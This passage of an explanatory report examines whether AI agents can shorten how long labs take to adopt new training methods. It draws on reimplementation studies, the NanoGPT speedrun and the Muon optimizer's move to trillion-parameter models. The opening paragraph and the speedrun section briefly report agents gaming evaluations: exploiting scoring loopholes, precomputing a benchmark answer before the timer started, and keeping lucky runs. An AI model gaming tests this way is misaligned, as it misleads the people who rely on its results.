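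Li and colleagues then took the best of the three attempts for each model and task, 252 in all, and classified them with the help of another model. In 111, the agent had added several established techniques to a standard approach. Only three held up as novel when checked by hand, and even these used familiar components in an unexpected way. One predicted the next frame of a video by estimating how things in the picture were moving. Another 16 solutions exploited a loophole in the scoring. In a separate experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro appeared to speed up SHA-256, a function that computes a digital fingerprint of data, by working out the answer before the timer started and returning it during the test.

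*TasteVal* (2026) sorted 540 experiments submitted by 18 models according to novelty, and also checked about 1,600 experiments from the models' best runs. It found no inventions. Experiments that modified a known recipe were rare until GPT-5.6 Sol, so newer models may be starting to move away from standard methods.

### Does adoption suit agents better than discovery?

These results suggest that agents may shorten adoption lag well before they make many discoveries. Adoption requires turning a known method into working code, which the agents in Li's study did reliably. A paper also gives the agent a direction, a number to match, and some reason to continue after a failed first attempt, since someone has already made the method work. Kirgis's agents had no such assurance and gave up early. Agents do best when they have a clear score to improve, as when they sped up the training of a small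 model.

Agents may have rarely produced new methods in these tests partly because of what the tests rewarded. Li's checker scored performance, so an agent that could score well with known techniques had no reason to invent one. The study is therefore better evidence that agents can use known methods than that they can't find new ones. InnovationEval gives stronger evidence about whether agents can find new methods, because its tasks explicitly called for something new.

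But InnovationEval also provides the strongest evidence that access to a paper may not be enough for an agent to reproduce its result. Fable 5 had the SDPO paper and still could not match its result, and Fable 5.1 abandoned SDPO after a few bad experiments even though it probably knew the method. Adopting a technique, like discovering one, requires deciding whether a disappointing result comes from a bad idea, a bad setting or a bug. Agents that drop a hypothesis after one weak test will also drop good published techniques. However, SDPO is only one technique, and matching a paper's full gain is demanding. A laboratory would often have the authors' code, and its researchers could step in when an agent gave up.

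Agents probably do suit adoption better, but by less than their skill at writing code suggests. Although they can already draft and run a rebuild, a person still has to decide whether to trust it. Laboratories could reduce that work by having several agents rebuild the same paper independently. In Li's study, the gap between the strongest and weakest models was 0.24 on average scores but only 0.12 on the best of three attempts, so repetition made up for much of the weaker models' unreliability. Picking the best attempt requires a trustworthy score, though, and copies of one model may all misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way.

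For a single technique, the saving is modest. If agents cut reimplementation in the invented timetable from a month to a week, including a person's checks, the new attention layer would still miss the month 6 training run and enter a model in month 12. Agents would help more with a long list of candidates. Rebuilding forty techniques at a month each would take one researcher more than three years, so a laboratory has good reason to leave most of them untested. If agents did most of that work, the laboratory could test techniques it would otherwise have ignored.

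## People and agents testing ideas on the NanoGPT speedrun

Once a laboratory has working code for a technique, it has to find out whether the technique helps. Laboratories mostly do this small-scale validation in private, but in the NanoGPT speedrun it happens in public. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible, and nearly every record comes with a date, a time and the code. In 2026 several groups set agents to work on the same problem, so their results can be compared with people's on the same kind of test.

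### A two-minute test

Contestants use one machine with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters). The clock stops when the model reaches a validation loss of 3.28, which means that, on text it has not trained on, it gives the correct next token a probability of about 3.8% on average (a geometric mean). Contestants may change the model's design, the training settings and the software, but not the training or validation text.

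The first entry, based on code by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, took 45 minutes in May 2024. According to Trendshift's *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of the contest's page, the record fell to 24.9 minutes that October with Muon, a new optimizer (the rule for updating the network) that has since spread to far larger models. It reached 5 minutes in November and 3 minutes in January 2025. Progress then stalled until the summer, when new ideas cut the time to 2 minutes 20 seconds. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* points out that contestants had not published many of those ideas anywhere else. Record 78, set in March 2026, took 85.56 seconds.

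In an April note, METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, argued that such contests are good evidence about automated research because the task resembles real AI research, the long history shows roughly how much work people put in, and agents can compete under comparable conditions. Results are also quick to check, because one run takes under two minutes and produces one number. Machines differ slightly, so contestants rerun the previous record on their own machine, and only the difference between that time and their new one counts. In one case, the official record was 86.10 seconds, but it took 86.74 on the contestant's machine. The new version took 86.22 there, so the official record fell by 0.52 seconds, to 85.58.

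### How many runs a 1% gain needs

Most records now improve the time by about 1%, and identical code gives a slightly different loss on every run. The contest therefore requires enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that the average loss meets the target. Changes that only make the software faster are exempt from this rule.

A worked example shows how many runs this can take. Suppose that the final losses of identical runs have a standard deviation of 0.0014, and that cutting the training time by 1% raises the loss by 0.0018. Both figures are realistic for the 2026 code. The noise in one run is then worth 0.0014 / 0.0018, or about 0.8%, of the training time. If a tester wants to accept only one worthless change in a hundred and catch nine in ten real ones, the number of runs needed is

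n = 13 × (σ / δ)²

where σ is the noise in one run, δ is the size of the gain and 13 comes from the two error rates. This assumes that the tester already knows the old version's average loss from many earlier runs. Measuring both versions afresh takes four times as many runs in total.

| True speed-up | Runs, if the old version is well measured | Runs, if both versions need measuring |
|---|---|---|
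| 2% | 2 | 8 |
| 1% | 8 | 32 |
| 0.5% | 32 | 126 |
| 0.1% | about 790 | about 3,100 |

Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs, so small gains soon cost more to confirm than they are worth.

Testing many ideas also makes some useless ones look good by chance. If someone tests 100 worthless changes with one run each, the best result will on average look like a 2% speed-up. With eight runs per change, the false speed-up falls to about 0.7%, which is still as large as the improvement in many real records. Rerunning the apparent winner removes this bias, as long as the tester counts only the new runs.

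Testers can save compute by screening ideas first. Suppose 12 of 100 ideas give a real 1% speed-up, close to the success rate in Narang's tests of transformer changes, and the other 88 do nothing. The tester runs each idea once and keeps those that appear to gain at least 0.5%. About nine good ideas and 23 worthless ones pass. The tester then gives each of these 32 ideas eight fresh runs, which confirm eight good ideas and, most of the time, no bad ones. This takes 356 runs in total. Giving all 100 ideas eight runs would take 800 and find about 11 good ideas, so screening saves more than half the compute but misses about three good ideas.

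### What a 1% gain costs people

In July 2026 METR estimated how much work people put into the speedrun by interviewing two contributors who had set 25 of the 82 records up to April. They had spent about 142 hours on six of those records, which together made training 9.8% faster. That is about 14 hours for each 1% of speedup. Individual records took between 5 and 40 hours.

METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours behind every record from its code and discussion. The AI estimates were about 37% lower than the contributors' own, so METR multiplied them by 1.58. This gave about 16 hours of work per 1% improvement across all records since January 2025. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. The cost per 1% stayed surprisingly flat while the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5.

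METR calls these figures very uncertain, and they are probably too low. The AI judge estimated that record 46 took about 7 hours, but its contributor remembered spending 40. The estimate also leaves out around 500 hours that one of the two contributors spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas. Dividing that time evenly among his 18 records would add about 28 hours to each, more than the 24 hours that the six records took on average.

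Contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One tried about 30 ideas in three days over Christmas, and the one that worked made training 3.1% faster. A contributor who ported a method from a paper did very little reading and instead spent almost all of two days adjusting the method's settings, until a change in the learning rate (the size of each update) made it work. Another record required changing one line, and most of the five hours spent on it also went to adjusting settings.

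It is less clear whether published techniques are quicker to test than original ones. By the AI judge's estimates, a change borrowed from elsewhere took about two hours per 1%, and an original one about eight times as long. But most early changes in the contest were borrowed, and large gains were easy to find then. Among the six records in the interviews, the three that drew on outside papers took about 17 hours per 1%, compared with 13 for the others. Six records is a tiny sample, but they come from the same period, so much of the eightfold difference is probably due to timing.

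### Six agents start from record 78

METR then ran six models as agents, each starting from record 78. Each agent had four machines with eight GPUs apiece and could spend up to $10,000 over five days on model use and experiments. METR told the agents to explore with a few runs and confirm promising changes with eight runs. Whenever an agent claimed progress, METR reran that version more than 40 times.

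GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make steady progress because they were keeping lucky runs, but the reruns showed no gain. Four other models made real progress, including GPT-5.5, which made training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8, which made it about 1.5% faster.

The speedrun's maintainer reviewed these two agents' changes and judged about 70% of them good enough to merge into the contest's code. Those changes accounted for roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's, which leaves real gains of about 0.9% and 0.5%. His favourite was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that feeds text to the GPUs. The agent found this opportunity by examining how long each training step took. Most of Opus 4.8's gain came from a shorter schedule that gave the final stage of training a larger share of the steps.

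The maintainer rejected changes that helped only because the contest ends when the loss reaches 3.28. Both agents, for example, found ways to save time just before that point. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions, mostly different combinations of a few settings. Even if none had been a real improvement, about six or seven would have passed a 1% significance test by chance. The maintainer called the agents' work "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought it less useful for other models. A lab looking for techniques for its next frontier model would care more about that objection than about the missing half percent.

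### The expenditure horizon

METR defined an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than a person only below that budget. The comparison includes the cost of the agents' model use and experiments, but for people it includes only labour. Leaving out people's GPU spending makes little difference here, since each contributor spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs across all their records.

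Assuming people spend $2,500 for each 1% speedup in training, the agents' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300 for Opus 4.8, with GPT-5.5 at $2,300. By the same estimate, if METR had spent Opus 4.8's whole $10,000 on people instead, they would have made training about 4% faster, compared with the agent's 1.5%.

Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its agents used their machines inefficiently. Cheaper experiments would still change the horizon little, because an agent's gains come quickly and then flatten out. If they level off at 1.3%, people would need about $3,300 to match them, whether the agent spent $3,000 or $500 to get there.

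The horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If people are as slow as the uncounted 500 hours suggest, the agents look considerably better than the headline figures.

METR lists several other reasons for caution:

- The study measured agents working alone. People using agents could do better than either, though in earlier METR research AI assistance sometimes made people slower.
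- Earlier agents had already contributed to the code, including record 72, which leaves fewer easy gains for the next agent.
- A developer may have trained its model on this contest. In test runs from the much older record 12, Opus 4.7 openly reused later records from memory. METR found no such knowledge of the records after 78.
- The method suits problems where progress comes in small, regular steps. If gains came in rare breakthroughs, both cost curves would be much harder to measure.

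The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports that the study left out Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, which were already available.

METR also argues that even if an agent beats a person at $1,000, a laboratory could not double the gain by running it twice, because each model can find only certain kinds of improvement. A second copy would mostly find what the first one found, and more money would not change that until a better model was available.

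### Newer models and longer searches

Results from another track of the contest suggest that better models do get better results. That track fixes the model and the data, lets contestants change only the optimizer and related settings, and counts training steps instead of seconds. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how the company let GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 work on this track for two weeks using idle machines. The agents used about 14,000 GPU-hours on about 10,000 runs. Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry.

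The agents had a lot of help. People stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, and both agents built on other contestants' published work. When the company required every idea to be new, neither agent beat the baseline. The agents were good at searching through settings and combining known methods, which is most of what validating a published technique involves.

The agents also made mistakes that would matter in a laboratory. They sometimes dropped a new optimizer after testing it without readjusting the learning rate, and Prime Intellect suspected that some of those optimizers deserved a better trial. Rerunning a test with the same settings can expose a false improvement caused by noise, but it won't reveal that a good method failed because it was badly tuned. The agents also kept adding components and seldom checked whether the old ones still helped. When Opus 4.7 thoroughly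 tested removing components and readjusted some settings, the record improved by about 20 steps.

By August Prime Intellect had tried 18 newer models in 153 runs. Its *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists Anthropic's Fable 5 first, with 2,726 steps, which closed 82% of the gap between the starting point and the human record. Fable 5's run lasted almost nine days, and after one day it had reached only 3,010 steps. The published percentages imply that the human record had by then fallen to about 2,600 steps.

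Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that its automated system achieved the best results to date on three benchmarks, one of them the training speed of a small model. METR warns that company reports like this one favour successes, because companies rarely publish searches that found nothing.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, released autoresearch, a small program that lets an agent run this kind of search overnight. His post about it drew wide attention (Kahn, 2026). The agent uses one GPU and works on a stripped-down version of nanochat, Karpathy's code for training a small chat model. It edits a single file of about 630 lines that contains the model and its training code, so it can change the architecture, the batch size or the size of the model. It then trains the model for five minutes, keeps the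 change if the result improves and undoes it if not, and tries another. This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 in a night.

Verdent, a software company, says Karpathy's own two-day run included 700 experiments. According to VibeCodeHQ, a blog, the agent found about 20 improvements on a 12-layer model, and the gains were additive and all carried over to a 24-layer model. If both accounts are right, about 3% of the experiments produced an improvement.

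The most informative part of the result is that the changes also helped a larger model. A change that looked good only because of a lucky five-minute run should not help a different model, so the tests with 24 layers guard against noise as well as showing that the changes work at a larger size. But the evidence is second-hand, and a 24-layer model is still tiny by frontier laboratories' standards.

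Keeping any change that beats the best result so far can also lead to rejecting real improvements, because a lucky run can set the bar too high. If noise were as large as in the speedrun example and a worthless change had set the bar 2% too high, a real 1% gain would pass a single run only one time in ten. Karpathy's agent may have rejected good changes for this reason. Rerunning the current best version now and then would lower the bar to its true level.

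A five-minute limit also favours changes that help early in training. A technique that helps only late in a long run would fail no matter how many times the agent tested it.

### Proposing, tuning and waiting

Agents can take over most of the human work in a small test. The contributors METR interviewed needed little time to code published techniques but spent hours or days adjusting them, and agents already do that adjusting well. Agents can also run independent tests at the same time. If each run in the 100-idea search takes five minutes, including start-up, one machine needs about 30 hours to do all 356. With 256 machines the search takes ten minutes, which is the minimum because the confirming runs can't start until the screening runs finish.

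However, the search uses the same 30 machine-hours either way. One contributor told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". The other mostly ran experiments one at a time on a single GPU, looking for oddities in the trained model's weights and mistakes, then testing an explanation. The agents replaced much of that thinking with more runs. Automation may therefore shift the limit on small-scale validation from people's ideas to experiment compute, unless agents become better at choosing what to test.

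Each test would take far more compute at a frontier laboratory than on the speedrun. Training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens. By that measure, one of Hugging Face's ablations for SmolLM3 used about 500 times as much compute as one run of the early 2025 speedrun record, which trained on 0.73 billion tokens. Eight repeats of the ablation would use about as much compute as 4,000 runs of the record. In the invented timetable, agents could remove most of the half month of researchers' work in this stage. The month and a half of computing would shrink only if the laboratory took machines from other experiments or its agents needed fewer tests.

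More small tests would also not show whether a gain carries over to larger models, but the contest offers some evidence that it can. In January 2025 the small-model record was 15 times as fast as Karpathy's original. When Keller Jordan, who runs the contest, applied the same approach to a model with 350 million parameters, it was 12 times as fast as the original for that size. Contestants later stopped using low-precision arithmetic in the larger model's last layer, though they kept it in the small one. At 1.5 billion parameters, an October 2024 version of the code matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of common sense for $233 instead of $576, a 2.5-fold saving. That version was about 3.5 times as fast as the original on the small model. These comparisons use different baselines, so the exact ratios mean little, but most of the gain carried over to a model 12 times the size. Frontier models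 are hundreds of times larger still, and some faults appear only in larger models.

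## How the Muon optimizer was fitted into trillion-parameter training

Keller Jordan published the optimizer Muon in October 2024, and it set a training speed record the same month. Nine months later the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI released a trillion-parameter model trained with Muon. By comparison, multi-query attention took 29 months to go from publication to use in PaLM. Muon's core fits in about a dozen lines of code, so reimplementing it took almost no time. Most of the work was integration, which meant running Muon across hundreds of chips and alongside each laboratory's own attention design without making training unstable.

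### From AdamW to Muon

After each batch of text, training software computes a gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each parameter on the model's error. The optimizer turns gradients into changes to the parameters. For about a decade most laboratories have used Adam or its variant AdamW. For every parameter *w*, AdamW keeps two running averages: *m*, of the gradient, and *v*, of the gradient's square. Leaving out small correction terms, the update is

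w ← w − η (m / √v + λw)

where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay, a slight pull towards zero. Dividing by √v gives each parameter its own step size, so a parameter with tiny gradients moves about as far as one with large gradients. AdamW ignores the fact that a layer's parameters form a matrix that acts on the data as a whole.

Muon updates the whole matrix *W* together:

M ← μM + G

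W ← W − η · orth(M)

Here *G* is the matrix of gradients, *M* is a running total of them, and μ is usually 0.95. We can write any matrix as UΣVᵀ, where *U* and *V* only rotate or reflect and Σ lists how strongly the matrix acts in each direction. Orthogonalising *M* means replacing it with UVᵀ, which sets all those strengths to 1. In transformers, a few directions usually dominate the update, and Jordan suggests that Muon succeeds because the weak directions also matter for learning.

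Computing the strengths exactly would be far too slow. Muon uses Newton-Schulz iterations instead, which need only matrix multiplication, an operation GPUs do very fast. The software scales the matrix so that every strength lies between 0 and 1, then repeats this step five times:

X ← 3.4445 X − 4.7750 (XXᵀ)X + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)²X

Each pass changes a strength *x* into 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵. After five passes, two directions that start at 0.01 and 0.5 end at 0.70 and 0.77, so a fiftyfold difference shrinks to about 10%. Jordan found that errors of up to about 0.3 in the final strengths did no harm. Muon updates only the matrices inside the network, and AdamW still updates the other parameters, such as the table that turns tokens into numbers.

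### Dating the stages

Laboratories had good reason to doubt a new optimizer. Researchers had published many that seemed to beat AdamW, often because they had tuned AdamW badly. The speedrun gave better evidence for Muon. A Muon step takes longer than an AdamW step, so anyone who could tune AdamW to learn as much from the same text could have set a record by switching back. The next 12 records, set by seven people, all kept Muon.

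| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Jordan publishes Muon |
| February 2025 | Moonshot publishes a paper on scaling Muon and Moonlight, a model with 16 billion parameters |
| July 2025 | Moonshot's Kimi K2 (1.04 trillion parameters) and Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 |
| February 2026 | Zhipu AI's GLM-5 (744 billion parameters) |
| By June 2026 | DeepSeek-V4 (1.6 trillion parameters in its largest version) |

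The February 2025 paper is *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025). *Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes the larger model, which ranked fifth overall and first among open models on a public leaderboard in July 2025. *On MUON optimization* (2026) reports that Muon and its variants are heavily overrepresented among the highest-scoring models whose developers have disclosed the optimizer. A closed laboratory may have adopted Muon, or something like it, earlier.

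Public documents allow only rough dates for the six stages at Moonshot:

| Stage | Evidence | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Moonshot's first paper on Muon | Between October 2024 and February 2025 |
| Reimplementation | Jordan had released working code | No separate date |
| Small-scale validation | Tests on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters | By February 2025 |
| Integration engineering | A version for many GPUs, then a fix for unstable attention | By February 2025, then by July 2025 |
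| At-scale verification | Moonlight, then a test model with 53 billion parameters | By February 2025, then undated |
| Institutional risk aversion | No record of who approved Muon for Kimi K2, or when | Unknown |

The team appears to have done both the integration engineering and the at-scale verification twice, because the larger tests exposed a problem that required changes to the code.

The big runs' share of the nine months can be estimated from the number of operations they needed. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so Kimi K2, with about 33 billion parameters active for each token and 15.5 trillion training tokens, needed about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, 40 times as many as Moonlight. Moonshot used H800 GPUs but did not disclose how many. If it used 2,048, each sustaining 350 trillion operations per second, Kimi K2's run took seven weeks, and Moonshot must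 have chosen Muon by about May 2025. At the same speed per GPU, Moonlight's run would have taken ten days on 256 GPUs.

On these assumptions, the two runs account for about two of the nine months. The rest went to researchers' work, tests that the papers don't report, and possibly waiting for Kimi K2's run to begin. Public sources don't show how much time each of these took.

### Weight decay and the size of updates

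Jordan's version of Muon had no weight decay. Liu and colleagues found that its advantage over AdamW shrank as they trained larger models on more text. The weights and the layers' outputs kept growing until the training software's number format could no longer represent them precisely. The team then trained a model with 800 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, about five times the efficient amount for its size. Plain Muon learned faster at first, but some weights grew too large. Muon with weight decay finished ahead of both plain Muon and AdamW.

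On the speedrun's much smaller model, weight decay did more harm than good, so a laboratory that tested it only at that scale would have rejected it. The fix adds one term to the update rule. Each of Moonshot's test runs would have taken about two days on a machine with eight GPUs, under the same assumption about speed as before. The time needed probably depended mainly on thinking, because someone had to suspect a fault that appears late in training and design a run long enough to show it.

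The second change concerned the size of the updates. Orthogonalising a matrix with *A* rows and *B* columns produces entries with a typical size of 1/√max(A, B), so larger matrices receive smaller updates. A layer with a long side of 8,192 would change half as fast, per entry, as one with a long side of 2,048. Moonshot's rule cancels the effect and adds the weight decay:

W ← W − η (0.2 · √max(A, B) · orth(M) + λW)

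The team chose 0.2 by comparing five values on small models. After about 2 billion tokens, the error on unseen text was 3.33 with 0.2, 3.31 with 0.4, 3.50 with 0.05 and 3.54 with 0.8, while AdamW's was 3.68. Updates of about 0.2 are also typical of AdamW, so a laboratory that switches to Muon can keep the learning rate and weight decay it has already tuned. Other teams therefore don't have to run this search, which Prime Intellect's agents sometimes skipped.

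Deriving the size formula takes half a page of algebra, and the test runs were short. Thinking also determined how long this change took, and an agent could plausibly do that thinking, since the formula follows from the definition of an orthogonal matrix.

### Does Muon halve the cost of training?

Moonshot's main claim is that Muon needs about 52% as much compute as AdamW to reach the same error. The team trained models of five sizes, from 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They first searched for AdamW's best settings by varying the model size, amount of text, learning rate and batch size, and repeated the search two or three times. They then reused AdamW's settings for Muon, so the comparison probably does not favour Muon. Compute determined how long this step took, because the search needed many complete training runs.

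The claim is less secure for very large models. The team fitted these curves, where *C* is compute:

Muon: error = 2.506 × C^−0.052

AdamW: error = 2.608 × C^−0.054

AdamW's error falls slightly faster than Muon's as compute grows, so Muon's advantage shrinks. For each tenfold increase in compute, the fraction of AdamW's compute that Muon needs rises by a factor of about 1.09. Kimi K2's run was nearly 9,000 times the size of the largest run in the comparison, and extending the curves that far would raise the fraction from 52% to about 74%. Rounding in the published exponents alone leaves a range of about 62% to 88%, and a fit extended that far beyond its data is unreliable. Still, the curves do not support a twofold saving at a trillion parameters.

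Other evidence also suggests a smaller gain. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that the speed-up from Muon and similar optimizers over a tuned AdamW fell from 1.4 times in models with 100 million parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. Moonshot's largest direct comparison was between Moonlight and a matching model trained with AdamW, after each had trained on 1.2 trillion tokens. Moonlight scored higher on a coding test (37.2 against 29.3) and a mathematics test (19.8 against 16.1), about the same on a broad knowledge test (60.4 against 60.2), and lower on a set of reasoning puzzles (43.2 against 45.3).

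Even a one-quarter saving on a frontier training run is a lot of money, and a lab gets it as soon as training starts. Multi-query attention was worthwhile only when a model was heavily used, which probably explains much of the difference between its adoption lag and Muon's.

### Splitting the update across GPUs

Large training systems divide the optimizer's running averages among many GPUs, and each GPU updates only its own slice of the parameters. This is easy with AdamW because each parameter's update depends only on that parameter's history, but Muon needs the whole matrix before it can orthogonalise any part of it.

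In Moonshot's solution, each GPU collects the missing slices of the matrices it shares, orthogonalises the full matrices and keeps only its own slice of the result. AdamW already sends 4 bytes per parameter to combine the gradients and 4 to share the new values. Muon adds 2, which increases traffic between GPUs by at most 25%. Muon also stores one running average instead of AdamW's two. Liu and colleagues reported no noticeable slowdown on their own cluster.

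Others found different ways to avoid computing a result and throwing most of it away. NVIDIA's training library Megatron now assigns whole layers to each GPU, so each GPU already has the complete matrices. In NVIDIA's tests on 256 of its GB300 chips, a model with Kimi K2's design trained about 2% slower with Muon than with AdamW. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on another large model, describes splitting the work by expert. Each expert in a mixture-of-experts model is a small separate network, so a GPU that holds complete experts can update them without sending any data.

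Some systems also split individual matrices across GPUs, and Megatron offers three ways to compute Muon's update in that case. Each GPU can collect all the pieces once and do the full calculation itself, which suits slow networks. The GPUs can instead share the calculation and communicate in every iteration, which suits slow chips. Or each GPU can orthogonalise only its own piece, which avoids communication but produces a different update.

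Most of this work was limited by how quickly engineers could write the code. A correct distributed version must produce the same numbers as a version on one GPU, up to rounding, so engineers can check it in minutes without training a model. Orthogonalising the pieces separately is an exception, because it produces a different update, and only a training run can show whether that update is good enough.

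### Four laboratories and exploding attention scores

The most serious problem appeared after Moonlight. An attention layer scores a pair of tokens by computing q·k/√d, where *q* is one token's query, *k* is the other's key and *d* is the number of entries in each. If one score is far higher than the others, the layer puts nearly all its weight on one token, and training can become unstable. The Kimi K2 team trained a test model with 53 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active for each token, using Muon without any safeguard, and the highest scores soon passed 1,000. Bai and colleagues note that scores this high usually bring sudden jumps in error and occasionally a run that never recovers. They saw such high scores less often with AdamW.

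Two existing remedies did not work for Kimi K2. Capping the scores after computing them still lets the underlying products grow. Rescaling queries and keys before comparing them requires the complete keys, and the model's compressed attention design does not reconstruct those when it generates text. The team instead added a step after each optimizer update, QK-Clip. For each head, the software takes the highest score *S* from the last batch, and if *S* exceeds 100 it computes

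γ = 100 / S

and multiplies both the query and the key matrix by √γ. If the highest score is 400, then γ is 0.25, both matrices shrink by half, and the score falls to 100. The team clips each head separately because only a few heads have the problem. With compressed attention the rule needs an adjustment, because heads share some of the key parameters and rescaling those would affect healthy heads.

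In the full Kimi K2 run, the scores rose quickly to the limit of 100, stayed there for about 30% of the training steps, and then fell to a normal range on their own. The run had no sudden jumps in error across its 15.5 trillion tokens.

The clipping code is short, and most of it specifies which parts of the matrices to shrink. Compute probably determined how long the work took, because the team needed a fairly large test model to see the problem clearly, more experiments to check that clipping did not slow learning, and the full run to show that it worked at a trillion parameters. The team split the model across GPUs the same way in small and large experiments, which made tests quicker to prepare because they did not have to rewrite the setup for each size.

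Two other laboratories did not need Moonshot's clipping, and a third had to do extra engineering to use it. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a different problem with Muon, which was that compressed attention performed worse than grouped-query attention in Zhipu AI's tests. The team then orthogonalised each head's part of the matrix separately, which made the two designs perform equally well, and the attention scores stayed stable without clipping. DeepSeek-V4's developers left clipping out because they normalise the queries and keys inside the attention layer, which *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) says prevents the scores from exploding. Motif 3's developers adopted Moonshot's clipping but had to find an efficient way to collect the highest score from every GPU.

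Because of these differences, a published fix saves other laboratories less time than expected. The right remedy depends on the attention design, and small tests do not reliably identify it. In May 2026, *When and Why Grouping Attention Heads Accelerates Muon Optimization* tested splitting by head on a model about the size of the speedrun's. The split version learned faster early on, but ordinary Muon later overtook it, and groups of a few heads did better than either. *Dion3* (2026) also tried the split and concluded only that it probably works well in other settings, such as GLM-5's. To find out whether the split helps its own model, a laboratory has to test it on that model, and compute determines how long that takes.

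Labs have not even settled on the number of Newton-Schulz iterations. Moonshot found that ten gave a more accurate result than five but did not improve the model, so it kept five. DeepSeek uses ten, in two stages with different coefficients.

### Shared software and cheaper orthogonalisation

Most teams do not write their own training systems, so they can use Muon only once somebody adds it to a shared library. PyTorch, the most widely used neural network library, now includes Muon, and its documentation lists Moonshot's update scaling as an option. DeepSpeed, a library for training across many GPUs, was harder to change. It joined the gradients into one long list before passing them to the optimizer, which suits AdamW but loses the matrix structure that Muon needs. The developers moved Muon's calculation ahead of this step.

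That work was slow to reach users. PyTorch's announcement of Muon support in DeepSpeed mentions DeepSeek-V4, so it dates from 2026, more than a year after Moonshot's scaling paper. It lists Kimi K2's clipping as a planned feature, although Moonshot published the algorithm in July 2025. These delays seem to come from a shortage of engineers' time, since the methods were public and the changes needed little compute.

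The last piece of engineering reduced the time spent on Muon itself. According to *Gram Newton-Schulz*, orthogonalising takes between 2% and 17% of training time in practice, depending on the batch size, the cluster and how the model is split. A count of the arithmetic suggests a smaller share. For ordinary dense layers, the extra work is at most *Tm/B* of the total, where *T* is the number of iterations, *m* is the width of the model and *B* is the number of tokens in a batch. For the largest Llama 3 model, that is 5 × 16,384 / 16,000,000, or about 0.5%.

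*Gram Newton-Schulz* describes a rearrangement of the standard method that gives the same answer with less computation. Many matrices in a large model are much longer than they are wide, and the standard method multiplies the long matrix ten times. The new method computes almost entirely with the small square matrix XXᵀ and multiplies the long one only twice. For a matrix four times as long as it is wide, this takes 68% fewer operations than a typical implementation.

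The first version matched the standard method in exact arithmetic, but rounding errors built up in the low-precision format that GPUs use for speed. When the developers trained a model with 430 million parameters, the error jumped repeatedly and the output eventually filled with infinities. They found that rounding had given the square matrix impossible negative values, and fixed this by recomputing the matrix partway through. With custom GPU code, the final version cut the time for orthogonalising by 40% to 50%, which would save about 1% to 8% of training time. Most of the effort went into code, but finding the rounding fault also took careful thought, and a small training run was enough to reveal it.

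### What agents have done on similar work

The best-known evidence on agents and low-level training code comes from AlphaEvolve (Google DeepMind, 2025). In this system, Gemini models propose changes to a program, software runs and scores each version, and the next round starts from the best ones. Google DeepMind used it on a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a chip, for the large matrix multiplications in Gemini's training. AlphaEvolve found a way to divide each multiplication into pieces that use the chip's memory better, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel accounted for about 5% of training time. The company also reported a 32.5% speed-up for a GPU kernel used in attention, and estimated that such work now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort.

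These are a company's figures for its own successes, and the task suited automation unusually well. Dividing a multiplication differently does not change its result, so the scoring software only had to measure time. *Gram Newton-Schulz* shows that such a score can mislead for other kernels. Its first version needed fewer operations and was mathematically correct, so an agent that counted operations or checked the algebra would have accepted it. To catch the problem, the scorer would have needed to include a short training run in the low-precision format.

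Newer results are mixed. The agents in Li and colleagues' study did worst on GPU programming, but GPT-5.5's best-received change in METR's speedrun study was systems work. Neither study required an agent to change how a large model is split across hundreds of chips. Faults in that kind of change may appear only when many machines run together.

Agents could still do much of the work on Muon, such as adding it to DeepSpeed, writing the distributed version and building faster kernels, because these tasks have known correct answers that can be checked quickly. If Moonshot's engineers took six weeks to write the distributed version and agents had needed one, the February paper could have appeared in January, assuming the other work was ready. But the team would still have needed the 53-billion-parameter test to see the attention scores explode, and the Kimi K2 run to find out whether clipping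 would control them for 15.5 trillion tokens.

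## How hyper-connections failed at larger scale and were repaired

Moonshot's attention scores exploded only in a fairly large test model. Hyper-connections, which change how information passes between a model's layers, had a similar problem that took longer to discover. A ByteDance team published the method in September 2024 and reported that it improved models and made their training more stable. In December 2025, DeepSeek reported that the same design became unstable in a model with 27 billion parameters, and published a repaired version. DeepSeek-V4 used the repaired version by June 2026, 21 months after the first paper.

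### Four streams instead of one

In a transformer, a residual connection adds each layer's output to its input instead of replacing the input with the output. This gives the original signal a direct path through the whole network, which keeps training stable even when there are many layers.

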